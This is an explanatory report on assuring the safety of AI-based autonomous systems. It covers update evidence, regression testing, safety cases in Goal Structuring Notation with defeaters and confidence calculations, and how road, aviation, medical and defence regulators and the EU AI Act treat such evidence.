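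Developers have also tracked disengagements, in which control passes from the software to a human driver. Zhao and colleagues show that statistical models can predict future disengagements and help developers plan their testing, but they argue against basing safety decisions on the trend. A falling rate may mean that the software has improved, that test drivers trust it more, or that the company has moved to easier roads.

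Nobody can yet measure how well near misses predict deaths in driverless cars, because there have been too few deaths. Rule violations are more useful for finding faults than for forecasting harm. In the school bus case, a rise in one kind of violation led engineers to a specific mistake in the software within weeks. To find faults this way, a monitoring team has to count each kind of violation separately and record how many chances there were to commit it.

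### Which old miles count after an update

Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine the records of many software versions. The fleet drove about four million miles a week in the second quarter of 2026, so a version that stayed in service for eight weeks would cover about 32 million miles. Even with no deaths, that record would show only that the version's death rate was below about 9 per 100 million miles, a limit more than eight times the human rate.

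A general decline in safety would show up sooner in injury crashes. Over 32 million miles, a software version would have about 21 injury crashes at Waymo's usual rate and about 120 at the human rate. But a fault that only affects how the vehicle responds to stopped school buses could leave the total almost unchanged.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference to give partial weight to miles driven before an update. Discarding those miles would waste evidence, and counting them in full would assume that nothing important had changed. The assessor states how confident they are that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old ones, and the method calculates how much weight to give the old evidence.

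Their example is a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of the total in winter and 9% in summer, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. The assessor also starts with 80% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios in each season. The aim is to show that the summer rate is at most 1 in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence that it is reaches 84.4%. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Each further winter scenario adds less.

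The software stays the same in this example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work. Zhao and colleagues consider new versions, again using the assessor's beliefs about how the old and new failure rates compare. Weather statistics cannot justify the belief that an updated version is no worse than the old one. An unchanged monitor and fallback could help justify it, but only if they handle the new version's errors as well as they handled the old one's.

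### Regression tests and changes agreed in advance

A regression test runs the new version on situations that earlier versions handled correctly and on those that exposed past faults. It can show whether an old fault has returned or the update has damaged a known ability, but it cannot reveal a new fault in a situation that the tests leave out. Testers can reduce this gap by adding situations. After the school bus recall, for example, they could add buses that stay stopped for a long time, buses with traffic waiting behind them, and requests to a remote assistant.

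A car that passes such a set of tests may still fail often in service. If it handles 300 simulated stopped buses correctly, its failure rate could be almost 1%. At that rate, a fleet that meets 1,000 stopped buses a week could illegally pass up to ten of them.

Developers can limit the harm by installing an update in a few cars first and returning to the old version if violations rise. But a fault takes longer to appear in a small group of cars. Suppose the fault occurs at one stopped bus in 500, and the first cars to receive the update together meet 100 stopped buses a week. It would take about 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of the fault occurring at least once.

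The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets developers of AI medical devices agree some updates with it in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. The developer describes the intended changes, explains how it will retrain, test and release each one, and assesses the possible harm. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. For an insulin pump, a plan might allow retraining on data from more adults if the dosing error stays within a stated limit for every age group. That plan would not cover extending the pump to children.

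A similar plan for driverless cars would have to cover more than the part of the software the developer intends to change. Waymo's August 2025 update changed its predictions of other road users, but the fault appeared in an older feature that used those predictions. Tests of prediction accuracy alone could have shown an improvement while the cars became more likely to pass a stopped school bus.

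## Building the safety case and judging how far to trust it

After a software update like Waymo's in August 2025, better predictions of other road users are evidence of safety only if someone has also explained how those predictions affect decisions. Developers set out this explanation in a safety case, such as SimLingo's, so that other people can check it.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Many developers draw the argument as a diagram. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) as the most widely used way to do this. A rectangle contains a goal, which is a claim that needs support. A parallelogram contains a strategy, which explains how a claim divides into smaller ones. A circle contains a solution, GSN's word for an item of evidence. Solid-headed arrows lead from each claim to whatever supports it. Hollow-headed arrows lead to the context,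 assumptions and justifications on which it depends.

The SACE guidance from Hawkins and colleagues includes GSN patterns that developers can fill in for their own system. The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The argument then treats operation inside and outside the operating domain separately. Black squares mark the points that need a separate argument for confidence, such as the claim that the list of hazardous scenarios is complete.

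### A small safety case for the shuttle

The example below follows this pattern for the component that decides when the shuttle enters a roundabout. All the details are illustrative.

| Element | Content | Attached to |
|---|---|---|
| G1 (goal) | The component is sufficiently safe in deciding when to enter a roundabout | Top of the case |
| C1 (context) | "Sufficiently safe" means fewer than 1 unsafe entry in 100,000 approaches with a cyclist or vehicle to the right | G1 |
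| C2 (context) | The operating domain is three named roundabouts, in daylight, without fog or snow | G1 |
| S1 (strategy) | Argue separately for operation inside and outside the domain | G1 |
| G2 (goal) | Inside the domain, the component stays within the limit | S1 |
| C3 (context) | List of hazardous scenarios from Decision Safety Analysis, checked by a separate team | G2 |
| G3 (goal) | If the belief state is correct, the component never enters when another road user is too close | G2 |
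| Sn1 (evidence) | A verifier's proof for a stated range of distances and speeds | G3 |
| G4 (goal) | With the errors its sensors really make, the shuttle stays within the limit | G2 |
| Sn2 (evidence) | 300,000 simulated closed-loop approaches with no unsafe entry | G4 |
| A1 (assumption) | Simulated road users and sensor errors match those on the route | G4 |
| G5 (goal) | Outside the domain, the shuttle stops in a safe place before the next roundabout | S1 |
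| Sn3 (evidence) | Track tests in fading light and artificial fog | G5 |
| A2 (assumption) | The tested software is the installed software | G1 |

The test result Sn2 comes from a simulator, but G4 is a claim about a real road. By the calculation in the previous section, 300,000 simulated approaches without an unsafe entry give an upper limit of 3/300,000, or 1 in 100,000, on the chance of an unsafe entry per approach, with 95% confidence. That limit applies to the real shuttle only if A1 is true. Evidence for A1 might include recordings of cyclists on the route and measurements of how often the sensors miss them.

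Strategy S1 also leaves a gap. Fog might arrive while the shuttle is entering a roundabout, where stopping could be dangerous. G2 and G5 could both have good evidence without covering that moment, so the case needs another claim about crossing the domain's boundary.

### Looking for reasons to doubt the argument

A defeater is a reason to doubt part of a safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a trial in which the shuttle repeatedly pulled out in front of cyclists. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim. For example, if every simulated cyclist wore a bright jacket, G4 might still be true, but Sn2 would be a poor reason to believe it.

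Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, make the search for defeaters a central part of a method called Assurance 2.0. They assess a case in four ways:

- whether the claims follow logically from the evidence and assumptions
- how probable the claims are
- whether anyone can find a defeater
- how much risk comes from the doubts that remain.

The larger claim must follow logically from the smaller ones. If they merely suggest it, the developers have to add what is missing. For example, an argument that goes through a list of hazards needs a "side-claim" that the list is complete and that the analysts considered combinations of hazards.

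Once a claim has a defeater attached, it and the claims that depend on it count as unsupported until someone resolves the doubt. If the doubt is justified, the developers have to change the argument and perhaps the shuttle. In the jacket example, they could add cyclists in dark clothing to the tests and repeat them. If they can refute the doubt, they keep a record of how, because a later reviewer may have the same concern.

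Some doubts will remain, and developers can accept one if they show that it could not cause significant harm. But minor doubts add up. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give the example of possible faults that a code-checking tool cannot settle and a person has to review. Ten of these might be acceptable, but not a hundred. The aim is that no credible new information would change the decision to accept the system.

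*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simple score for this process, the number of defeaters resolved out of the number raised. A case that resolves nine out of ten scores higher than one that resolves three out of four, even if the one it leaves unresolved is the most serious. A developer can also raise the score by adding defeaters that are easy to dismiss. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording the reasoning, assumptions and severity behind each defeater, especially when someone dismisses it.

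### How much a test result adds

Passing a test is strong evidence only if an unsafe system would probably have failed. One way to measure this is the ratio

P(pass | claim true) / P(pass | claim false)

or its logarithm. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report calculates the chances of passing for a software test, using invented figures. Correct software passes 98.5% of the time, but faulty software also passes 33% of the time, partly because the method for judging each result is unreliable. The ratio is about 3. After a pass, confidence that the software is correct is 99.5%, but their starting figures imply that it was already 98.5% before the test.

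They then add a check that the specification is clear enough to test. When a specification passes this check, faulty software passes the test only 13% of the time, and the ratio rises to about 7.5. The final confidence rises only from 99.5% to just under 99.9%, so an assessor who looked only at that figure would see little difference.

### Two tests that share a simulator

Suppose the shuttle's developers add a second result for G4, from a search for likely failures that also found no unsafe entry. The assessor would be 90% confident in G4 on the basis of either result alone. If the weaknesses of the two tests were independent, the remaining doubt would be

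0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01,

and confidence would rise to 99%.

However, both tests used the same simulator. Suppose there is an 8% chance that it misrepresents cyclists so badly that neither result is useful. If the simulator is sound, each test has a separate 2.2% chance of being inadequate because of how the testers chose the scenarios. The doubt about one test is still

0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022 ≈ 0.10,

but the doubt that remains after both is

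0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022² ≈ 0.08.

Confidence is therefore 92%, so the search added only two percentage points. More tests in the same simulator could never raise it above 92%.

A small track test with a dummy cyclist might justify only 70% confidence on its own. If its weaknesses are independent of the simulator's, combining it with the random simulated approaches leaves a doubt of 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 97% confidence. The track test therefore adds more confidence than the search did, even though it is the weaker test. The developers could also check the simulator against recordings of real cyclists. If this reduced the chance of a serious error in the simulator from 8% to 1%, the two simulated tests together would justify about 99% confidence.

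### Attaching a probability to the whole case

To calculate confidence in the top claim, assessors have to combine figures for many smaller claims. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on part of a case about the misuse of AI in cyberattacks. That part had seven components, and the argument needed all of them, so 95% confidence in the result required 99.3% confidence in each. The researchers doubted that anyone could justify such high figures for judgements about the future.

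They had used two simple rules from Assurance 2.0 that Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend for general use. The rules give low figures for almost any large case and barely reflect the argument's structure. In the newer method, the calculation depends on why the smaller claims support the larger one. The table shows the results for three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the three claims support the larger one | Calculation | Confidence |
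|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and their dependence is unknown | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 1 | At least 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each builds on the ones before | Multiply 90%, 89% and 95%, the confidence in each given the earlier ones | 76% |
| Each covers a different part of the risk | Take a weighted average | 86% |
| Each supports the whole claim, but their weaknesses overlap completely | Take the highest | 90% |
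| Each supports the whole claim, and their weaknesses are independent | Subtract the product of the doubts from 1 | 99.7% |

An assessor who sees only the final percentage cannot tell which of these calculations produced it, and the calculation may be the wrong one. For example, if two equally important and independent hazards each have a 90% chance of being under control, the weighted average is 90%, but the chance that both are under control is 81%.

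The new method can also lower the calculated confidence when supporting evidence is added. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that software contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%. Together they give 99.5% if they are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby are only 90% confident of that independence, so they multiply by 0.9 and get about 89.5%, which is less than testing gave alone. The true figure should be at least 95%, because the table's rule gives 95% even if the two overlap completely.

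*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a critique by Graydon and Holloway, found little evidence that any such technique gives trustworthy results in practice. They altered the published examples for 12 techniques and got implausible answers from all of them. In one kind of example, a very weak claim barely affects the result because it is averaged with 19 strong ones. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 would reject the weak claim at the logical stage, before anyone calculated a probability. This only protects against claims that reviewers recognize as weak.

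Defenders of numbers point out that words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people interpreted "fair chance" differently. But before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty, despite their engineers' concerns. Bloomfield and Rushby cite both cases and recommend using probabilities mainly to compare arguments and find weak points. In the shuttle example, the calculation is most useful for showing that the developers should check the simulator next.

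### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Nancy Leveson, co-author of the STPA handbook, is a prominent critic of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, among her objections. An engineer whose job is to argue that the shuttle is safe may stop looking once the argument seems convincing. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

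The best-known example of a bad safety case concerns the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. After one was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent review. He reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was essentially a paperwork exercise, which was full of errors, had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". A page from MIT's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the Nimrod example to illustrate a culture in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to achieve it.

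There is also little evidence that safety cases work, although *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reports that most practitioners consider them effective. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) explains that evidence is scarce because the accidents that safety cases are meant to prevent are rare and industries prepare the cases in very different ways. An industry's low accident rate may therefore be due to something other than its safety cases.

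Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern, but reject the objection that developers write safety cases only after finishing a system. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, one contributor replied to Leveson that some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment in civil aviation, which does not use the safety case system. The contributor had seen no systematic bias in how assessors judged safety cases. This is one person's experience, and it concerns assessors more than the engineers who write the cases.

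Independent challenge addresses bias more directly. Barrett and colleagues recommend involving outsiders whose explicit task is to find flaws. Developers can also start from the claim that the shuttle is unsafe and try to refute every reason for believing it. Bloomfield and Rushby call this eliminative argumentation and cite its successful use on real systems. The method directs attention to possible failures, but developers can refute only the reasons that someone has thought of.

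Researchers could test these remedies without waiting for accidents. They could give several teams the same design with known flaws, have some teams write a conventional case and others an eliminative one, and count the flaws each team finds.

### What learned components add to the problem

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto that introduced the method, observes that safety cases have worked well for traditional systems but have struggled with autonomous systems that use machine learning. One reason is that the method expects developers to understand almost completely how a system works, and nobody understands a large neural network that well.

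Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, examine the gaps that developers would have to close before AI-based autonomous systems could match the integrity of conventional safety-critical ones. They analyse the causes of uncertainty in the safety arguments and propose extending conventional methods within a single framework, which they say may partly reduce the gaps.

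Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a supplier may also update a language model that a product depends on without telling the product's owner. If this happened to the shuttle, assumption A2 would be false and all the test results would be for an older version.

### Safety cases that change with the system

A safety case can include instructions for when to reopen it. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose a framework that links the claims in a GSN diagram to monitors and verification results. It works as follows:

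1. During design, software generates parts of the argument from the results of model checking, and updates them when those results change.
2. During operation, monitors check the assumptions. A claim reopens if an assumption fails or if confidence in the claim falls below a set level, such as 95%.
3. After an update or a persistent alert, engineers classify the affected claims as valid, invalid or uncertain. They decide which evidence to renew first according to its cost and its importance for safety.

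The example is a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. It slows down when radiation exceeds one threshold and stops to await recovery when it exceeds a higher one. Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design stage, and engineers in that stage still have to link the results of one of the two verification methods by hand.

For the shuttle, a monitor could compare the speeds of real cyclists with those in the simulator. If electric bicycles became common and many cyclists rode faster than the simulated ones, assumption A1 would fail and G4 would reopen. But the monitor would not detect changes it did not measure, such as cyclists joining the roundabout from a new path. Updating the diagram automatically also does not show that its reasoning still holds.

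### Can language models review a safety case?

Safety cases can be very long. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues cite one for an air traffic control system with more than 500 pages and nearly 400 supporting documents. They tested whether language models could help review such cases. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, used these to write instructions for four models, and had the models review cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing.

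DeepSeek-R1 did best and GPT-4.1 second, ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models found some real problems, but also invented others and made comments too general to be useful. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. All four models are now several generations old, so newer ones may do better.

The study scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. These scores do not measure what share of serious flaws a model would miss. To measure that, researchers could plant known flaws in sound cases and record how many the model found and how many false ones it reported. For example, they could remove assumption A1 from the shuttle's case and check whether the model reported that nothing connected the simulator to the road.

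Barrett and colleagues used language models in place of a panel of experts to estimate probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but not necessarily more accurate. Models trained on similar text may also share the same mistakes, so agreement between them can add little evidence that an estimate is correct.

### What an independent assessor needs to see and repeat

Bloomfield and Rushby explain that assessors normally review the developers' safety case rather than rebuild it, though they may commission further analysis of their own. A widely used review method by Tim Kelly has four stages. The reviewer works out what the argument is, checks that it follows the rules of the notation, checks that it is expressed fully enough to judge, and then looks for ways to defeat it. Reviewers who have to piece together the argument from hundreds of pages may spend most of their effort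 on how it is presented and have little left for trying to defeat it.

For the shuttle, an assessor would need the definition of "sufficiently safe", the operating domain, the hazard analysis and the reasons for each assumption. They would also need the training log, individual test results and evidence that the simulator is realistic. An assessor cannot tell from a summary of 300,000 safe approaches whether the developers excluded failed runs or changed the software halfway through. The record of doubts should include those the developers dismissed and why they dismissed them.

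The assessor should then repeat a sample of the work on the exact version due for release. If 60 randomly chosen simulation runs all reproduce their reported results, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the reported results are wrong. These reruns check the records but not the simulator's accuracy, so the assessor also needs scenarios that the developers have not seen and some tests on a real shuttle. It also helps to trace one hazard through the whole case, such as the cyclist whom the sensors fail to detect, and check that the requirement, training examples, test results and fallback all concern the same cyclist, conditions and software version.

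## What regulators require

Regulators decide how much of this evidence a developer has to produce, and whether anyone outside the company examines it before the system goes into service. In the EU, a manufacturer has to convince an approval authority before it sells a driverless car. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) explains that US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards that do not explicitly address driverless systems, and that each state decides whether the vehicles may operate. The rules can also change when a component goes from advising an operator to acting on its own.

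### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the two versions of the rules, which share the same technical basis. UN Regulation 185 is for places that approve each type of vehicle before sale and accept one another's approvals, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for a wider group that includes the US and China. It is not binding, and each country decides how to put it into its own law.

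Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on 30 July that they had six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

According to UN News (2026) and Inside Global Tech, a manufacturer has to provide:

- an audited safety management system, meaning the company's processes for finding and controlling dangers over the system's whole life
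- a safety case, which argues that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- test results from simulation, tracks and public roads, with evidence that the simulators and other test environments are credible
- monitoring after release, with reports of significant safety events to the authority.

The vehicle also has to record data about safety-related events. Under draft guidance, the vehicle's display would show when the system was switched on and off, which helps establish who was driving. To explain a crash like the one in Tempe, investigators also need to know what the system detected and predicted.

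The rules contain few fixed tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Japan's representative told the World Forum the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks. The authority instead audits the scenarios the manufacturer chose to check that they cover conditions the manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

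Several matters from earlier sections remain unsettled. Papers from the UN working groups, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, show what delegates still want to change:

- The UK has suggested possible new requirements for what a vehicle does when it expects remote support and does not get it.
- Japan has proposed working out whether end-to-end models need their own requirements.
- In July, a drafting group put off the question of what to do when a vehicle stops in a place that contributes to a later collision.

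### What counts as a careful driver

Manufacturers have to work out for themselves what the comparison with a human driver means. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs calls for them to explain how they define and apply it. They can compare the system with a reference driver, assess its behaviour directly, or combine methods, with no approach presumed better than another.

The choice of reference driver can decide whether a vehicle passes. At 30 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to brake for a pedestrian travels 10 metres further before braking than one who takes 0.75 seconds. If only the faster driver could have stopped in time, a manufacturer that uses the slower one as its reference could excuse its vehicle for hitting the pedestrian. Two manufacturers could therefore both claim to match a careful driver while holding their vehicles to different standards.

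The UN rules also prohibit the system from creating unreasonable risk for its occupants or other road users, as Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* notes. This condition would still matter for a vehicle that matched a careful driver on average but was much worse near cyclists.

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same words but sets two aims. The government's Statement of Safety Principles, still in draft, must seek to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that their use makes the roads safer overall. A vehicle could achieve the second aim but not the first. If careful drivers have one injury crash per million miles and drivers overall average two, a vehicle with 1.5 would make the roads safer by replacing average drivers, but would be less safe than a careful driver. Waymo's crash figures compare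 its cars with average drivers, so they are better evidence for the second aim than for the first.

Under the British Act, a company applies to the government for authorisation and is then responsible for how the vehicle drives. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information. These offences matter in a system based on safety cases because the company knows far more about its software than the government does.

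### Approval beforehand or action afterwards

No US federal agency has to accept a safety case before a driverless car goes into service. NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall afterwards, as it did over Waymo and the school buses. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) sought opinions on the draft global regulation, including possible conflicts with US standards. A country that decides it cannot adopt such a regulation only has to explain why in writing. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and remote assistance, but it will take comments until at least July 2027.

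China's mandatory national standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative told a UN working party that the national rules build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions. For example, if the person who should take over from a Level 3 system does not respond, the vehicle must be able to change lanes as part of reaching a safer state, a requirement that a tester can check directly.

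A one-time vehicle approval does not suit software that changes every few weeks. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* argues that periodic certification cannot keep up with updates. The UN rules partly address this by requiring audits of the company's processes and monitoring of its vehicles. The Netherlands has proposed going further with an "AI management system" that would remove the need for a new approval with each model update. This would make updates faster, but Waymo's August 2025 update shows the danger of relying on process alone. A company can follow its procedure for changes and still miss how a new prediction model affects an older feature.

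To monitor safety, regulators need to know what to count. The European Commission presented research on possible indicators, based on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A regulator cannot tell from this score how many crashes to expect when close following becomes twice as common.

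### Aviation: more evidence as the pilot's role shrinks

In European aviation, the applicant has to satisfy EASA that the design meets its safety requirements. Later changes to the design also need approval, and manufacturers and operators have to report safety problems.

EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published in November 2025, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, along with acceptable means of compliance. Acceptable means of compliance are methods that EASA already accepts, so an applicant who follows one does not have to argue from scratch that it is adequate. An applicant who uses another method must show that it meets the same requirements. The proposal covers Level 1 and 2 systems that learn from data, where a person still has authority or shares it with the system. EASA intends to issue a later proposal that would apply the general specifications to particular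 areas of aviation.

The June 2026 draft of Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper covers Level 3, which the formal proposal does not, but it is still a draft, and the guidance is non-binding. The rules are therefore least settled for systems whose decisions no pilot checks, even though these systems most need evidence about their decisions.

Applicants also need engineering methods that satisfy the rules. SAE and EUROCAE, which write many of aviation's technical standards, began jointly developing one for machine learning, known as ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. It covers the development process and complements EASA's W-shaped learning assurance. Regulators must recognise such a standard before it becomes an accepted way to comply.

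### Medicine: when advice counts as a device

US law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, and so from FDA review. The software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from a sensor or diagnostic test.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
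- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

Software that suggests a starting insulin dose from a patient's records could meet all four criteria. The same software would be a device if it read a continuous glucose sensor, even if a doctor made every decision. The component that automatically sets the dose in an insulin pump is also a device. Its developer must show the FDA that it is safe and effective, or that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The FDA can agree to some later changes in advance.

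In January 2026, the FDA relaxed one point in its guidance on these conditions. It had previously expected exempt software to offer several options. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA still considers urgency, because a clinician who has to act at once has no time to review the reasons for a recommendation.

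The fourth condition requires only that clinicians be able to check the advice, so a developer can meet it without measuring how many errors they catch. In the colorectal study described earlier, wrong advice led clinicians to change many correct answers. That software analysed images and so would not qualify for the exemption, but a doctor reading a written recommendation may be just as easily persuaded.

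### Defence: realistic tests and human judgement

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers have to test weapons in realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts, and test them again after changes. Senior officials must review most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input, once before formal development and again before the weapon enters service.

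The directive also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, with clear information about what the system is doing. This is directly relevant to the second Patriot shootdown, in which an officer did not expect the launchers to fire. But the directive exempts some supervised systems from senior review if they defend crewed bases against sudden attacks. Patriot does much the same job, so the exemption can cover the kind of weapon that gives operators the least time to judge.

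UK policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936 (2024), requires testing throughout a system's life and makes named senior people responsible for AI risks. Under Defence Standard 00-056, contractors also produce a safety case, an explicit argument that connects the tests to a safety claim. The US directive relies more on the tests themselves and on senior officials' approval. Neither country specifies what share of wrong target selections an operator has to catch.

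### The EU AI Act and safety components

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent conformity assessment. A component counts as a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger people, so a system that advises instead of acting is not automatically exempt.

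The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, and show that the system is accurate and robust. It must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. The Act sets no minimum number of errors that these people must catch, so it is easier to show that a system has a stop button and good instructions than to show that the oversight works.

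These duties apply directly to products such as medical devices. Cars and aircraft have their own EU safety laws. For them, the Act mainly requires legislators to take its high-risk requirements into account when adding AI rules to those laws. EASA's proposals are part of that process. The Act excludes systems used only for defence.

The original dates were August 2026 for uses listed in the Act, including safety components in road traffic management, and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

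### The same component as adviser and as actor

A component may choose an emergency response, such as steering around an obstacle, abandoning a landing, changing an insulin dose or firing at a missile, and then either carry it out or leave that to a person. The table shows how the required evidence differs between the two cases.

| Regime | A person makes or supervises the decision | The component acts by itself |
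|---|---|---|
| UN road rules | Evidence that the assistance works within limits and keeps the driver engaged | Safety case for the whole driving task, audited processes, credible tests and monitoring |
| EASA's guidance and proposals | Learning assurance, and evidence that the pilot can use the advice or take over | Evidence for safe operation without the pilot, under guidance still in draft |
| US FDA | Possibly no FDA review, if the software meets all four conditions | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, or of equivalence to an existing device |
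| US defence | Realistic tests, and controls that operators understand | The same, plus senior review unless exempt |
| EU AI Act, for a safety component | Full high-risk duties, including protection against automation bias | The same duties, with oversight suited to the system's autonomy |

The first row covers assistance that can steer and brake as well as advise. The UN's rules for such systems, published on EUR-Lex, leave responsibility with the driver and rely on the driver to compensate where the system may not follow traffic rules. They also state that drivers supervise less as a system improves. *Briefing*, from the European road safety group ETSC, points out that two cars may look nearly identical to their drivers even though the driver is responsible in one and the system in the other.

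The supervised car can therefore come to market with less evidence about its decisions, even if its driver has become almost as inattentive as a passenger. The FDA's exemption has a similar weakness because it also depends on a person catching errors. Regulators could ask developers to measure how often people catch these errors before accepting less evidence about the component.

### Prescribed tests or developers' arguments

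Prescribed tests are easy to repeat, and their results are easy to compare because every manufacturer's vehicle faces the same obstacle at the same speed. An authority can check the results without understanding the software. But even a long list of tests covers few of the situations that occur on the road, and developers can train the system on a published list.

One advantage of requirements that state the result and leave the method open is that a developer's argument can cover hazards particular to one design, such as a shuttle that cannot detect cyclists in low sun. AAMVA (2026), which represents motor vehicle administrators in North America, supports the UN draft for its focus on performance-based requirements. But the developer selects the evidence, which can lead to serious failures when nobody challenges it, as with the Nimrod safety case.

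Few regulators rely on only one approach. The EU's existing rules for fully automated vehicles (on EUR-Lex) set performance requirements and tests, but also require documents from the manufacturer because the systems are so complex. China's rules add detail to the UN's approach. An authority could also use the safety case to choose its own tests. If the case claims that a shuttle always yields to cyclists, the authority could test this with a roundabout, time of day and cyclist's speed that the developer has not seen. This would prevent the developer from preparing for the specific test and give the authority evidence that the developer did not select.

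### Can regulators judge the arguments?

Assessors of a safety case need to understand simulation, statistics and machine learning, and they need time to look for what is missing. In September 2026 the UK listed requirements in UN Regulation 185 with no specific assessment provisions, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. Because of these gaps, two authorities could reasonably examine the same safety case in different ways. A guidance document is meant to help, but its target date for adoption is March 2027, after the regulation may already have taken effect.

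An authority may also struggle to get the evidence. The UK and its approval agency have considered letting suppliers obtain separate approval for a driving system that several manufacturers could install. This would avoid repeating the same audit for each vehicle, but they warn in their paper that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. The public sees even less of the evidence, and The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) says that many US communities know little about how companies validate safety or respond to failures.

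Under mutual recognition, countries accept one another's approvals. At a UN meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the requirements for an authority's competence would also apply to countries that accept another's approval. The UK's representative replied that they would apply only to the authority granting it. A country without specialists can therefore benefit from another's expertise, but a mistake by one authority can put an unsafe system on the roads of many countries. Manufacturers may also prefer whichever authority examines their systems least closely.

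The UN has set up workshops to help authorities apply the rules consistently. They will run until November 2028, by which time Regulation 185 could have been in force for almost two years.
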